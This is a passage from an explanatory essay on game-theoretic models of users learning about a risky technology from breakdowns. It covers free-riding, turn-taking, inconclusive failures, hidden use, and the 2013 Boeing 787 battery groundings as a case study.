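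Whether this loss deters shirking depends on how news arrives. With the continuously fluctuating payoffs that Bolton and Harris studied, the belief constantly moves up and down, and even a very short round has a good chance of producing slightly better news. As rounds get shorter, the value of continued cooperation falls more slowly than the gain from shirking, so the threat of losing that cooperation deters shirking whenever the rounds are short enough.

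The threat is weaker if news arrives only as occasional successes. Users close to giving up will stop anyway unless someone succeeds in this round, so shirking can be punished only after a success, which is unlikely. The others may also be unable to carry out the punishment, because a success can make the risky option attractive to each of them individually. Hörner and colleagues found that full efficiency is possible if and only if a success at the efficient cutoff leaves the users too pessimistic for any of them to go on alone. This condition fails in an example with five users, where successes come at rate 1 from a good option and 0.2 from a bad one. A lone user gives up when the probability of "bad" reaches 0.545. The five users give up at 0.550 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium and at 0.60 in the best equilibrium with threats, but would continue to 0.73 if they decided together. When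 successes are conclusive, threats do not change the cutoff.

In the 2022 journal version, Hörner and colleagues conclude that the familiar trade-off between free-riding and encouragement comes from the equilibrium concept economists have adopted rather than from the bandit model itself. This seriously challenges reading Proposition 2 as a prediction of what users of a risky technology will do.

Hörner and colleagues' theorem does not cover breakdowns, however. In their closing remarks, they only conjecture that threats would achieve efficiency with breakdowns too. The lack of explicit cost formulas is an obstacle only when breakdowns are inconclusive, but they offer no proof for conclusive breakdowns either.

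The running example illustrates their reason for the conjecture. Suppose two users hold a belief just below the efficient cutoff of 0.50. After a short round, either a machine has failed and the belief is 1, or nothing has failed and the belief is still close to 0.50. Either way, it is above 0.40, the level above which a user alone prefers the safe option. If one user shirks, the other can therefore switch to the safe option for good, and the shirker's best reply is to do the same. This threat is credible whatever happens in the round, which is not the case when news arrives as successes.

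The threatened loss is also larger than the gain from shirking. At a belief of 0.45, a user who shirks for a hundredth of a period saves about 0.016. If the trial then ends for good, that user's expected cost rises from 1.80 to 2, a loss of about 0.20. This example covers only one belief. A proof would have to cover the whole range, including beliefs below 0.40, where a user would run the machine even alone and a permanent boycott would no longer be credible.

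If the conjecture is right, the slow start between 0.333 and 0.456 and the missing trials between 0.456 and 0.50 occur because users cannot or will not make their testing depend on what others have done. This may well be true of small, anonymous users and of users who cannot see how much their neighbours use the machine. Two large firms that follow each other's fleets are better placed to make threats, but carrying them out would be costly for both. After a lapse at 0.45, both firms would pay 2 under the punishment and only 1.80 if they resumed the joint trial. If they can talk to each other, they have a reason to forgive the lapse, and the threat is unlikely to deter a firm that expects forgiveness.

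## When users take turns at carrying the risk

Users who cannot threaten one another may still do better than sharing every trial, as long as everyone knows whose turn it is to use the risky option. At a belief of 0.45, two users in the symmetric equilibrium each put 3% of their activity on the risky option and wait a long time for news. One of them could instead use it fully while the other watched. Keller and Rady also studied equilibria of this kind, in which each user is always either fully on the risky option or fully off it, and a user's role still depends only on the current belief.

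### Who runs the machine at which belief

When the belief is below p† = 0.333, both users run the machine at full use in every Markov perfect equilibrium. At 0.333, each user's expected cost is 4/3, and the costs at higher beliefs follow from this figure.

The Bellman equation implies that a user whose neighbour is running the machine joins in only if their own expected cost is below 2 − c(p). The two are equal at p = 0.333, and above that the expected cost rises with p while 2 − c(p) falls, so the user stays out. A user whose neighbour is not running the machine should run it if the expected cost of doing so is below 2, since otherwise nobody runs it and nobody learns anything. Exactly one of the two users therefore runs the machine when p is between 0.333 and some higher belief.

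To find that higher belief, suppose one machine runs while the belief falls from p to q, where the users change roles. The chance of getting there without a failure is (1 − p)/(1 − q). The time it takes discounts later costs by the ratio of the odds of "bad" at q to the odds at p. Multiplied together, these give the weight that a user at p should put on arriving at q:

w = [(1 − p)²/p] / [(1 − q)²/q].

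A user who watches has a cost of 2 per period unless the trial reaches q, where the expected cost becomes u(q). The watcher's expected cost is therefore 2 − w[2 − u(q)]. A user who runs the machine alone until it fails has an expected cost of 5p. If the users switch roles at q, the runner's expected cost from there is u(q) instead of 5q, so the runner's expected cost at p is 5p − w[5q − u(q)].

In the most unequal division of the work, user B runs the machine alone at beliefs just above 0.333, up to the highest belief at which B is willing to do so. B's cost reaches 2 at a belief of 0.436, so A has to take over above that. A only watches at the lower beliefs and has an expected cost of 1.64 at 0.436, which is low enough for A to do some testing. A's cost reaches 2 at 0.483, and above that neither user runs the machine.

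Beliefs fall during a trial without failures, so the users go through these stages in the opposite order. A starts, B takes over when the belief falls to 0.436, and A rejoins at 0.333.

| Belief p | Who runs the machine | A's cost | B's cost | Average | Cost per user in the symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | B | 1.431 | 1.516 | 1.473 | 1.449 |
| 0.40 | B | 1.550 | 1.775 | 1.663 | 1.655 |
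| 0.42 | B | 1.600 | 1.900 | 1.750 | 1.770 |
| 0.45 | A | 1.746 | 2.000 | 1.873 | 1.958 |
| 0.47 | A | 1.902 | 2.000 | 1.951 | 2.000 |

A runs the machine when the belief is below 0.333 or between 0.436 and 0.483, and leaves it alone between 0.333 and 0.436. A single user would never stop using a machine because it had become more likely to be good, but A stops at 0.436, only because B takes over. If A had to go on alone from 0.45 to 0.333, A's expected cost would be 2.08, and A would not start. Keller and Rady note that no equilibrium exists in which every user has a cutoff and runs the machine at all beliefs below it.

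### Why the free-rider does worse

At a belief of 0.45, A runs the machine and B watches at no risk. Yet A's expected cost is 1.75, while B's is 2.00, the same as B's would be if the risky option did not exist.

B gains nothing because A stops too soon. A's turn lasts at most 0.055 of a period. If the machine fails in that time, B stays with the safe option at a cost of 2. If it does not fail, which has a probability of about 98%, B becomes more optimistic, but the belief only reaches 0.436, where B must take over the risk. At that belief, B is indifferent between running the machine alone and giving up, so B's expected cost is again 2.

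For A, the same short trial leads to a long stretch of learning from B without running the machine. B has to run the machine for 0.44 of a period without a failure before A joins in, about eight times as long as A's turn. The extra cost of running the machine is higher during A's turn, at 1.5 to 1.6 per period, than during B's, when it falls from 1.5 to 0.67. But B's turn is so much longer that B has the worse role, and A's expected cost is lower than B's at every belief between 0.333 and 0.483.

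Both users would therefore prefer to go first, but the model does not determine which of them does, because swapping their roles gives another equilibrium. If each user expected to have A's role, both would run the machine from 0.45 to 0.436, and then each would stop and wait for the other. They can take turns only if both expect the same order.

The users can divide the work more evenly by swapping roles more often. The average cost at each belief stays the same, because one machine is running whoever owns it. At a belief of 0.45, frequent swaps bring each user's cost close to the average of 1.87, so both are better off than in the symmetric equilibrium, where each user's cost is 1.96. Under the most unequal division, B's cost at that belief is 2.00, which is worse than in the symmetric equilibrium. The average cost reaches 2 at a belief of 0.483, and two users start no trial above that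 belief, however often they swap.

### Taking turns compared with sharing

When users start at a belief of 0.45 and run one machine at a time, their belief falls to 0.333 in 0.49 of a period if nothing fails. In the symmetric equilibrium, this takes 1.29 periods. Taking turns also makes trials possible at beliefs between 0.456 and 0.483, where users in the symmetric equilibrium do not test at all. These comparisons favor taking turns, but they do not establish that it is better throughout.

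Keller and Rady's Proposition 3 shows that, just above p†, the average cost is lower in the symmetric equilibrium than in any equilibrium where each user is fully on or fully off the risky option. This holds for any number of users.

This happens because total use drops from 2 to 1 at once at p† when users take turns, whereas in the symmetric equilibrium it falls gradually from 2 as the belief rises. At a belief of 0.333, the average cost is 4/3 under both arrangements, but raising the belief by 0.01 adds about 0.040 to the cost in the symmetric equilibrium and 0.055 when users take turns. At 0.36, total use in the symmetric equilibrium is 1.25, and two users without failures reach 0.333 in 0.08 of a period, compared with 0.12 when they take turns.

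Proposition 3 applies only to beliefs close to p†. In the running example, the symmetric equilibrium loses its advantage at about 0.406. Its total use falls below one machine at a lower belief, about 0.37. Its average cost remains slightly lower at 0.40 because a trial that starts there has to pass through the beliefs just above 0.333, where sharing is faster.

Users could also take turns at first and switch to sharing when the belief has fallen to about 0.37. Every user's action is still a best response, so this satisfies the Bellman equation. At a belief of 0.45, the average cost would be about 1.857, lower than under either arrangement alone, and trials would start at beliefs up to 0.487 instead of 0.483. In their model of conclusive successes, Keller and colleagues pointed out a similar improvement from combining the two arrangements.

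### Why taking turns always wins when news is good

Keller and colleagues proved that, in that model, users who swap roles a finite number of times have a higher average payoff than users in the symmetric equilibrium. This is true even with the most unequal division of the work, at every belief where users in the symmetric equilibrium divide their activity between the two options. In a 2003 version of the paper, they reported that their numerical calculations gave the same ranking at more optimistic beliefs, which the proof does not cover.

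Suppose the numbers in the running example again stand for gains. When the option has an 80% probability of being bad, their formulas give each user an expected payoff of 2.15 in the symmetric equilibrium. If one user instead tests at full use until that probability reaches 86%, where a lone user would stop, the average payoff is 2.23.

The difference again comes from which way beliefs move while nothing happens. Users who wait for successes move towards the beliefs where the symmetric equilibrium works worst. Even those who start out optimistic may end up there, which lowers their payoff too. Users who watch for breakdowns instead move away from the beliefs where sharing is slowest. Once the belief is 0.36, what they would have done at 0.45 does not affect their costs, so the symmetric equilibrium can be better near 0.333 even though it does badly at 0.45.

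The direction of movement also reverses the position of the free-rider. In the example with successes, the user who watches from 0.80 onwards has an expected payoff of 2.33, compared with 2.13 for the one who tests. Nobody will take over from the testing user, while the watcher benefits from any success and will not have to test later. Before this last stretch, the future watcher is therefore willing to test to bring it closer, while the user who must test last would rather put it off. In both models, users do well when their own testing leads to a stage in which somebody else takes the risk, but that stage comes at the most pessimistic beliefs with successes and at more optimistic ones with breakdowns.

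Frequent swaps can also lengthen a search for successes. If turns keep getting shorter as the users grow pessimistic, no user ever has a last turn, so each can test expecting the other to follow. Keller and colleagues showed that users can then continue almost to the efficient stopping point (0.90 in the example), although they approach it too slowly. But Keller and Rady found that such rapid swapping would not widen the range of beliefs at which users test for breakdowns.

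In *Bandits in the lab*, Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) observed "lonely pioneers" and frequent changes of action among their subjects, as well as the turn-taking already mentioned. Hörner and colleagues remark that the experiment leaves unexplained why subjects did not follow the simple cutoff of the best equilibrium with threats. The experiment delivered news as successes, so it does not show whether people would compete to go first when the danger is a breakdown.

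### More than two users

With three users in the running example, all three run the machine at beliefs below 0.308, two run it between 0.308 and about 0.345, and one runs it from there up to about 0.533. How they share the testing now affects the belief at which trials begin. A second user joins the pioneer only if their own expected cost is low enough, and a user who must do most of the later testing waits longer before joining. A fairer division brings in the second user slightly earlier, which lowers the average cost at every more pessimistic belief and so lets the first trial start at a higher belief.

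In this example, moving from the most unequal division to an almost equal one raises the starting belief only from 0.5334 to 0.5336. Whether users share or take turns matters much more. In the symmetric equilibrium, three users start only when their belief is below 0.474, while the efficient cutoff is 0.571.

The gap widens in larger groups. Keller and Rady's equations imply that ten users who take turns and divide the work almost equally would start at beliefs up to about 0.67, compared with 0.50 in the symmetric equilibrium and 0.79 if they decided together. At a belief of 0.60, ten users would therefore try the machine if they took turns, but not in the symmetric equilibrium.

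Taking turns helps a large group because each user's contribution is decisive. In the symmetric equilibrium, most of the testing continues even if one user does slightly less. When it is one user's turn, nobody else will run the machine at that belief, so refusing ends the trial for everyone. The user accepts the extra cost for a short time because the nine others will take their turns later. The starting belief is still below the efficient cutoff, and the arrangement only works if all ten users know the order and can see when each turn ends.

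## Failures that do not settle the question, and the Boeing 787 batteries

In the running example, one failure proves that the machine is bad, because a good machine never fails. In practice, even good machines sometimes fail. Suppose a good machine fails at a rate λ0 of 0.1, or once in ten periods of full use on average, and the other figures stay the same. A good machine then costs 0.8 per period, still less than the safe option's 2, and a bad one costs 8.

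Each failure now multiplies the odds of "bad" by ten. Users who start with a belief of 0.01 move to about 0.09 after one failure and to about 0.50 if another follows at once. Whether they should go on after the first failure depends on what they would do after the second. When breakdowns are conclusive, the expected cost after a failure is always s. Here, the expected cost after the first failure is the cost of continuing with a belief of 0.09, which depends on the cost at 0.50 and at all the lower beliefs the users may reach if nothing else fails. The users have to work out all these costs together.

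### How many failures a group should tolerate

Keller and Rady show in their Proposition 4 that the cooperative solution still has a single cutoff. Everyone runs the machine at full use while the belief is below the cutoff and stops once it is above, so a failure ends the trial only if it lifts the belief past that point. The cutoff has no closed formula, but continuity still determines it, and the cost curve again has a kink there.

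To see how continuity does this, suppose the group calculates, for each possible cutoff, the expected cost of starting a trial exactly at that cutoff. With the myopic cutoff, now 0.17, the cost is below 2 because the users run the machine only when it is currently the cheaper option. With a cutoff near 1, the cost is close to 8 because they keep using a machine that is almost certainly bad. At some cutoff in between, the cost must equal 2, the cost of the safe option. Keller and Rady prove that only one cutoff satisfies this condition.

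They also derive a lower bound from the plan that is best when breakdowns are conclusive, in which all users stop for good at the first failure. If good machines can fail too, that plan has an expected cost per user of

(rh/N + s) [Nλ1p/(r + Nλ1) + Nλ0(1 − p)/(r + Nλ0)],

which is 1 + 3p for two users. It is cheaper than the safe option as long as p is below

(r + Nλ1)(s − λ0h) / ((rh + Ns)(λ1 − λ0)),

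or 0.33 for two users. The group can do better than this plan, since users who are nearly certain that the machine is good should not give it up over one failure. At p = 0 the plan costs 1 per period, although a good machine that they kept running would cost only 0.8. The efficient cutoff is therefore above 0.33, and two users whose belief has risen to 0.09 should carry on.

| Users | Lower bound | Efficient cutoff | Efficient cutoff if good machines never fail |
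|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Solving the continuity condition numerically gives the third column. The bound is accurate only for small groups. A hundred good machines together produce a failure every tenth of a period on average, so a large group that stopped at the first failure would soon abandon a good option.

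The efficient cutoffs are lower than in the conclusive case mainly because a good machine is now worth less. For two users who start at the cutoff, a bad machine costs each of them 2.03 more than the safe option before they stop, almost the same as the 2.00 in the conclusive case. A good machine saved each of them 2 in that case. Now its failures reduce the saving to 1.2, and the chance that the users will abandon it by mistake reduces it to 1.04.

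Two users who start at a belief of 0.30 have a 24% probability of eventually giving up a good machine, mostly because it fails before they have gone long enough without a failure to become confident in it. If they start at 0.01, the probability is only 1%. Like users who wait for successes, users who face inconclusive breakdowns can therefore abandon a good option through bad luck. They can also fail to start it in the first place.

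How many failures the users should tolerate also depends on timing. Two users should continue after one failure if their belief beforehand is below 0.049, and stop if it is between 0.049 and 0.34. If a first failure raises their belief from 0.01 to 0.09, it takes 0.38 of a period without another failure for their belief to fall back below 0.049, so a second failure ends the trial only if it comes sooner than that.

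### Users who decide separately

Proposition 5 covers users who decide separately. The game again has exactly one symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium, with ranges of beliefs for full use, partial use and no use. Use begins at a more pessimistic belief than a lone user would accept, so encouragement persists. That belief is still more optimistic than the efficient cutoff, so free-riding persists too.

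To prove this, Keller and Rady guessed the belief at which use begins and worked downwards from it. For conclusive breakdowns, they had started from the belief where everyone runs the machine at full use and worked upwards. They could not do that here because the cost at that belief depends on the costs after a failure. For the right guess, the cost curve lies between the lone user's curve and the cooperative one, and approaches the cost of a good machine as p goes to zero.

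In the example with two users, both use the machine fully up to a belief of about 0.22 and partly up to about 0.305, which is between the lone user's cutoff of 0.27 and the efficient one of 0.34. A failure can now make them cut back without stopping. If the machine fails while both are using it fully at a belief of 0.035, their belief rises to 0.27 and each reduces their share to about 26%. Under the efficient plan, both would stay at 100%. Free-riding therefore affects how users respond to a failure as well as how they begin.

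Equilibria in which users take turns are harder to construct. Suppose two users take turns at beliefs between 0.25 and 0.30. A failure at a belief between about 0.032 and 0.041 would send them back into that range, where one of them has a better role than the other. Their expected costs therefore differ at those more optimistic beliefs too, even though both run the machine there, and a trial without failures will pass through those beliefs. When news arrives as inconclusive successes, Keller and Rady could avoid this problem by having users take turns near the belief where all testing stops. A success would then lead into that range only from beliefs so pessimistic that users never reach them. They report that another method, which they had used to calculate equilibria numerically for successes, also works for breakdowns with some changes. They left out the details because their earlier arguments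 already show that the kink appears in these equilibria too.

### When the kind of failure carries information

All of this assumes that large losses are no more typical of a bad machine than small losses are. Suppose instead that a good machine has minor failures at a rate of 0.09 and major ones at a rate of 0.01, while a bad machine has both at a rate of 0.5. A minor failure then multiplies the odds that the machine is bad by about 5.6, and a major one multiplies them by 50. An incident should even make users more optimistic if it happens more often on a good machine than on a bad one, as might be true of a protective switch tripping.

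Keller and Rady left this case open in the 2015 paper because their methods rely on knowing in advance which way the belief will jump. They dealt with it in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, where the risky option can have any finite number of quality levels. Its payoffs can combine a continuous, fluctuating flow, which represents ordinary business, with sudden events, which represent crises. The distribution of event sizes may differ between quality levels, so an event can be good or bad news.

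They could solve such a general model because its users do not discount. Each user minimises the total extra cost, over all time, compared with someone who knows the quality from the start. At a given moment, with two quality levels, that extra cost is (1 − p)(s − λ0h) + kc(p). The first term is the loss from not using a machine that may be good, and the second is the extra cost of the user's own testing. Because only the total counts, and learning is proportional to total use, the user should choose the share k that makes the extra cost per unit of information as small as possible:

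[(1 − p)(s − λ0h) + kc(p)] / (k0 + M + k).

Here M is the other users' total use and k0 is the free background information, measured on the same scale. Encouragement disappears because the expression has no term for the future. For a user who does not discount, the stage at which the others join in is worth the same whenever it begins, so a pioneer gains nothing by bringing it forward. If the machine is good, the background information ensures that users will reach that stage anyway. Only the losses along the way matter, and these depend on everyone's current use.

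If the background supplies a tenth as much information as one machine at full use and λ0 is 0.1, a lone user stops at a belief of 0.69, as do a hundred users in the symmetric equilibrium.

### Two battery failures in nine days

On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston airport. The aircraft was less than three weeks old and had flown 169 hours. The passengers had already left, and one firefighter suffered minor injuries. The official US investigation, the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), traced the fire to a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells. The cell overheated, and the heat spread to the other seven. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board.)

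On 16 January, another battery of the same model failed in an All Nippon Airways 787 that was climbing over Japan with 137 people on board. The crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, and four passengers suffered minor injuries on the evacuation slides. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014), one cell had again overheated and damaged the others, but there was no fire.

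Regulators and airlines did not treat the first failure as conclusive. Four days after the Boston fire, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a review of the aircraft's critical systems, but the 787s kept flying. After the second failure, the two Japanese airlines voluntarily stopped their 787 flights. Later that day, the FAA prohibited American 787s from flying until their operators had modified the batteries, and authorities in other countries followed. By then, Boeing had delivered 50 787s to seven airlines, according to AINonline's *NTSB Finding Adds Wrinkle to 787 Battery Probe* (2013).

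Boeing had predicted that a 787 battery cell would vent, releasing gas or smoke under pressure, about once in 10 million flight hours. Both failures involved venting, and they happened before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been right, the probability of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

The evidence for the prediction was weak. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had no service record for the new cell, so it used the record of about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design, none of which had failed. The NTSB noted that GS Yuasa had not compared the two types' operating conditions. Establishing so low a rate also takes a very long record without failures, about 30 million hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million hours.

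Boeing also relied on a 2006 test in which engineers drove a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. The cell released smoke, but the heat did not set off the neighbouring cells. The test battery had no ground wire, unlike the battery in the aircraft. When Japanese investigators repeated the test with a ground wire, the heat spread from cell to cell.

### What the two failures implied

These figures allow a rough Bayesian update. Suppose a good battery fails once in 10 million hours, as Boeing predicted, and a bad one fails once in 100,000 hours. Suppose also that when the 787 entered service, an observer thought there was a 1% chance that the battery was bad. The 1% prior and the bad battery's failure rate are illustrative, and nobody published such figures at the time.

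Under these assumptions, 52,000 hours of flying alone multiply the odds of "bad" by e^(−0.515), or about 0.60, and each failure multiplies them by 100. The odds start at 0.0101 and rise to 0.60 after the Boston fire, a belief of 0.38. After Takamatsu they are 60, a belief of 0.98. This calculation treats all 52,000 hours as flown before the first failure, so it slightly understates the belief after Boston.

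| Assumed rate of a bad battery | Belief after Boston | Belief after Takamatsu |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 1 in 26,000 hours | 0.35 | 0.995 |

The last row uses the rate that the fleet experienced, which is the most unfavourable choice because it comes from the failures. With a bad rate of 1 in 100,000, a more trusting observer who started with a belief of 0.1% would have reached 0.86 after both failures. The first row has the same ratio of failure rates as the example with λ0 = 0.1, and the belief rises in almost the same steps.

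On most of these assumptions, the first failure was a serious warning and the second was close to decisive, which agrees with what the authorities did. It is harder to judge whether they should have grounded the aircraft after the Boston failure. If a failure in flight could destroy an aircraft, h is very large and the cutoff very low, so even a belief of 0.09 might be too high to keep flying. Letting the aircraft fly is easier to defend for someone who expected a failure to do limited damage, as Boeing's analysis suggested.

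The calculation treats the failures as independent once the quality of the battery is known, but they may not be. The Japan Transport Safety Board noted that the failures occurred in cold January weather, and suspected that low temperatures had contributed. If a cold spell makes several failures likely at once, the second failure adds less information about the battery's quality than the calculation assumes.

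The other problem is that the calculation counts only how many failures occurred. Boeing had identified overcharging as the only cause that could produce fire as well as smoke, and had required the chance of overcharging to be below one in a billion flight hours. AINonline reported that flight-recorder data soon showed the Boston battery had stayed within its 32-volt limit. Boeing had also assumed that a short circuit would make only the affected cell vent. The Boston fire contradicted both assumptions and showed that Boeing's analysis had missed a way for the battery to fail. The kind of failure was very informative here, contrary to the assumption in the 2015 model.

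### How a rival responded

Airbus was developing the A350, a competitor to the 787, and had planned to use lithium-ion batteries from another supplier, Saft. On 15 February 2013, a month after the grounding, Airbus (2013) announced that the A350 would enter service with nickel-cadmium batteries instead. The company said it was confident in its own lithium-ion design, but pointed out that the causes of the 787 failures were still unexplained.

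Keller and Rady introduce their model with this episode, which clearly shows the basic mechanism. Boeing and its customers bore the losses, while Airbus learned from the failures without bearing those losses and switched to the option with known costs. The episode doesn't show whether there was an encouragement effect, however. Airbus had already chosen lithium-ion before the failures, and there is no evidence of whether it did so earlier because it could watch Boeing.

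The company's own explanation also fits the model poorly. A spokeswoman said the aim was to protect the A350's entry-into-service date, as Business Recorder's *Airbus drops lithium-ion batteries for A350* (2013) reported. Airbus denied having any safety concerns, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Airbus to ditch lithium-ion batteries*. A manufacturer has good reason to say this about its own design, so the denial is weak evidence. But even if the Saft battery was sound, regulators might have taken longer to approve it after the 787 failures, and a delay would have been expensive. Boeing's failures would then have harmed Airbus regardless of what they revealed about the technology, whereas in the model one user's failure affects the others only through their beliefs.

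The model also assumes that the risky option has the same quality for everyone. Airbus and Boeing used different batteries in different installations, and Airbus vice-president Charles Champion maintained that the A350's design had always been safer than the 787's original design, according to FlightGlobal. A failure of one design is therefore only partial evidence about the other. This problem remains when users do not discount future payoffs, because the formula for their best choice holds only if everyone's risky option is of the same type.

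Airbus kept flying lithium-ion batteries on all its development aircraft, the A350's chief designer told Bloomberg in remarks carried by BEST Magazine. These test flights carried no paying passengers, so Airbus could keep learning while each failure would do less damage. Users in the model cannot choose a less harmful way to learn, because every unit of use brings the same expected loss and the same information.

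Airbus later returned to lithium-ion batteries. The European regulator approved the design, and Satair (2016), which distributes the batteries, announced that they would enter airline service that year on a Finnair A350. According to FlightGlobal, American approval was still pending when the first aircraft with the batteries began commercial flights.

### Redesign after a failure

Boeing's response departs furthest from the model. Users in the model can continue with the risky option or abandon it, but they cannot change it. Boeing kept lithium-ion batteries but redesigned them. It added insulation between the cells, changed the charger to put less electrical stress on them, and enclosed each battery in a sealed steel box with a duct that carries heat and gas out of the aircraft. In April 2013, about three months after the grounding, the FAA approved the changes and required them before the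 aircraft could fly again.

Experimentation is more attractive when users can redesign the machine after a failure. In the running example, a good machine never fails. Suppose that the first failure shows users how to repair a bad one, and that a repaired machine costs each user 1 per period, including the repair, against 2 for the safe option. The lone user's cutoff then rises from 0.40 to 0.44. If two users can both use the repair, their efficient cutoff rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and when they decide separately they start at beliefs up to 0.52 instead of 0.46. The original model's cutoffs are therefore too low when users can learn from a failure how to prevent the next one.

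The 787's engineers did not have that knowledge. Neither the American nor the Japanese investigators could establish what had caused the short circuits. Boeing therefore tried to make failures less likely in several ways at once, and to limit the damage if a cell failed anyway.

On 14 January 2014, after the redesign, another main battery failed in a 787 at Narita airport near Tokyo. The Japan Transport Safety Board counted three such events in less than 250,000 flight hours, far above the predicted rate of one in 10 million hours, and asked the FAA to review the estimate. At the predicted rate, the probability of even one failure in the roughly 200,000 hours after the first two was only about 2%. One event is too few to show how much the redesign lowered the failure rate, but it makes a rate as low as Boeing's original prediction unlikely.

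The redesign could still succeed by reducing the loss from each failure. In the running example, suppose a steel box cut that loss from 8 to 1.5. A bad machine would then lose 1.5 per period, less than the safe option's 2, and users would run it whatever they believed about its quality. They would no longer face the dilemma on which the model rests, because λ1h would be below s. However, the box would add weight, which would reduce the advantage that made lithium-ion attractive.

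Nickel-cadmium batteries had a similar history. According to FlightGlobal, they commonly have heavy enclosures because of a series of in-flight fires in the early 1970s, when the industry was switching from lead-acid batteries. Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium in 2013 as the safe option, but it had once been risky, and engineers had made it safe partly by containing its failures.

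## When failures are public but use is hidden

The 787 investigators could compare two battery failures with 52,000 hours of flying because airlines do not hide how much they fly. In other cases, failures are public but use is private. People do not announce that they are evading tax, for example, but others usually hear about it when they are caught. Bonatti and Hörner's *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation* (2016) analyses this situation, and its other examples include new medical devices and hydraulic fracturing. It keeps the model of conclusive breakdowns but changes one assumption. Everyone still sees a breakdown, but nobody sees who is using the risky option.

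A period without failures then has two possible explanations. The machine may be good, or the neighbour may not have switched it on yet.

Hidden use also rules out the punishments seen in some earlier models, because users cannot punish a neighbour for not testing if they cannot see how much the neighbour tests. Bonatti and Hörner therefore need only Nash equilibrium, in which each user's plan is a best reply to the others' plans. Hörner and colleagues' objection to Markov strategies, that they exclude threats by assumption, does not apply here.

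### Why no fixed starting date works

In the running example, two users who start with a belief below 0.333 both run the machine from the beginning, as they do when use is visible. If they start above 0.40, the lone user's cutoff, neither ever runs it. If they start between 0.333 and 0.40, each user's best starting date depends on the neighbour's.

Suppose the belief is 0.36 and a user knows when the neighbour will start. If the neighbour starts at once, joining immediately has an expected cost of 1.440, and waiting 0.12 of a period lowers this to 1.431. By then, if the neighbour's machine has not failed, the belief will have fallen to 0.333 on that evidence alone.

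If the neighbour will not start for a whole period, waiting until 0.12 after that date gives a loss of 1.791, compared with 1.751 for starting at once, so the user should start at once. Starting at a date in between is no better, because nothing happens before the neighbour starts and a user who is willing to go first gains nothing by delaying. Waiting and going first are equally good when the neighbour's date is 0.64.

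No pair of fixed start dates can satisfy both users. If one starts at once, the other waits until 0.12. But the first user would then do better to wait until 0.24, at a cost of 1.494, than to start at once, at a cost of 1.516. Each further reply is 0.12 later until the date passes 0.64, when the best reply is to start immediately and the cycle begins again. Bonatti and Hörner prove that such a cycle rules out fixed plans at every belief between the two cutoffs, and they extend the result to larger groups.

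With visible use, two users at this belief each put 63% of their activity on the risky option. Hidden use makes such partial use unstable. Suppose a user who had planned partial use secretly runs the machine at full use for a while, and nothing fails. This user is now more optimistic than planned and wants to continue at full use. If the neighbour had seen the extra testing, they would have become more optimistic too and used the risky option more, which would have tempted the first user to cut back. Because the neighbour saw nothing and carries on as before, the first user doesn't face that temptation.

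Users also have a reason to delay a given amount of testing rather than spread it out. Waiting postpones the extra cost of the risky option, and the neighbour may have a failure in the meantime that makes the test unnecessary. At the beliefs where users hesitate, the best plan is therefore always to stay with the safe option until some date and then switch completely to the risky one.

### Drawing the starting date at random

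The solution is for each user to start at a random date, so that the neighbour cannot plan around it. Firms do not literally randomize, so economists often interpret the randomness as the effect of small private circumstances that outsiders cannot predict, such as a delayed budget or a cautious manager.

The probabilities must make every possible starting date equally good. Starting a moment later saves some of the extra cost of the machine but slows down learning. How much it slows learning depends on m, the probability that the neighbour has already started, given that the machine is bad and nothing has failed. In the running example, Bonatti and Hörner's condition for a user who has not yet started becomes

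m = 2(1 − p)/(3p) − 1.

At p = 0.36 this is 0.185, and it rises to 0.333 as the belief falls to 0.333. A more optimistic user is more eager to start, so the neighbour has to be more likely to provide free information for the user to remain indifferent.

Combining this condition with Bayes' rule gives the probability that a user has started by time t:

F(t) = (2e^t − 1)/(A − 1), where A = 1/[1 − 1.5p₀/(1 − p₀)].

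Here p₀ is the initial belief. With p₀ = 0.36, A is 6.4. The formula holds until t = ln 1.6, or 0.47 of a period, when everyone who has not yet started does so.

Each user therefore starts at once with probability 18.5%, waits until the last possible date, 0.47, with probability 59.3%, and starts at some date in between with probability 22.2%. In about 35% of cases both users wait until 0.47, so nobody learns anything for almost half a period.

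Every starting date in this range has an expected cost of 1.60, and partial use has a higher one. If a user imitated the average neighbour by gradually raising their share from 19% to 33% and then switching to 100% at date 0.47, the neighbour would learn just as much as from the random starting date, but the user's expected cost would be 1.616.

With two users, this is the only equilibrium, symmetric or not. Equilibria in which users take turns at the risky option no longer exist, because a user who has started never goes back to the safe option before a failure. For three or more users, Bonatti and Hörner prove that there is only one symmetric equilibrium but leave open whether there are asymmetric ones.

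### The same record, different beliefs

Users who have seen the same failures can now hold different beliefs. Suppose one user in the example started at once, the other waited until time 0.47, and nothing has failed by then. The first user's belief has fallen to 0.24 because their own machine has run for 0.47 of a period without failing. The second user's belief is still 0.33 because they know only that the neighbour has reported no failure, and the neighbour may not have been running a machine.

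The second user's belief would be 0.26 if they could see that the neighbour had started at once, and still 0.36 if they could see that the neighbour had waited. Because they can't see which happened, their belief falls between the two. The lack of failures also makes it look more likely that the neighbour has been waiting. If the machine is bad, the probability that the neighbour has not started by time 0.47 is 67%, up from the 59% the second user would have given beforehand.

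After time 0.47, both users know that both machines are running, but neither knows how long the other's has been running. While no failure occurs, both users' beliefs fall, and the odds of "bad" stay 1.6 times as high for the user who started later. If a failure occurs, both beliefs jump to 1 and the disagreement ends.

That would change if good machines could fail too. Bonatti and Hörner consider a full analysis of this case out of reach, but expect the disagreement to grow. After a failure, users with a longer record of their own might go back to the machine while others stopped using it. If everyone stopped, their beliefs would continue to differ because no new evidence would arrive.

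### What hidden use costs

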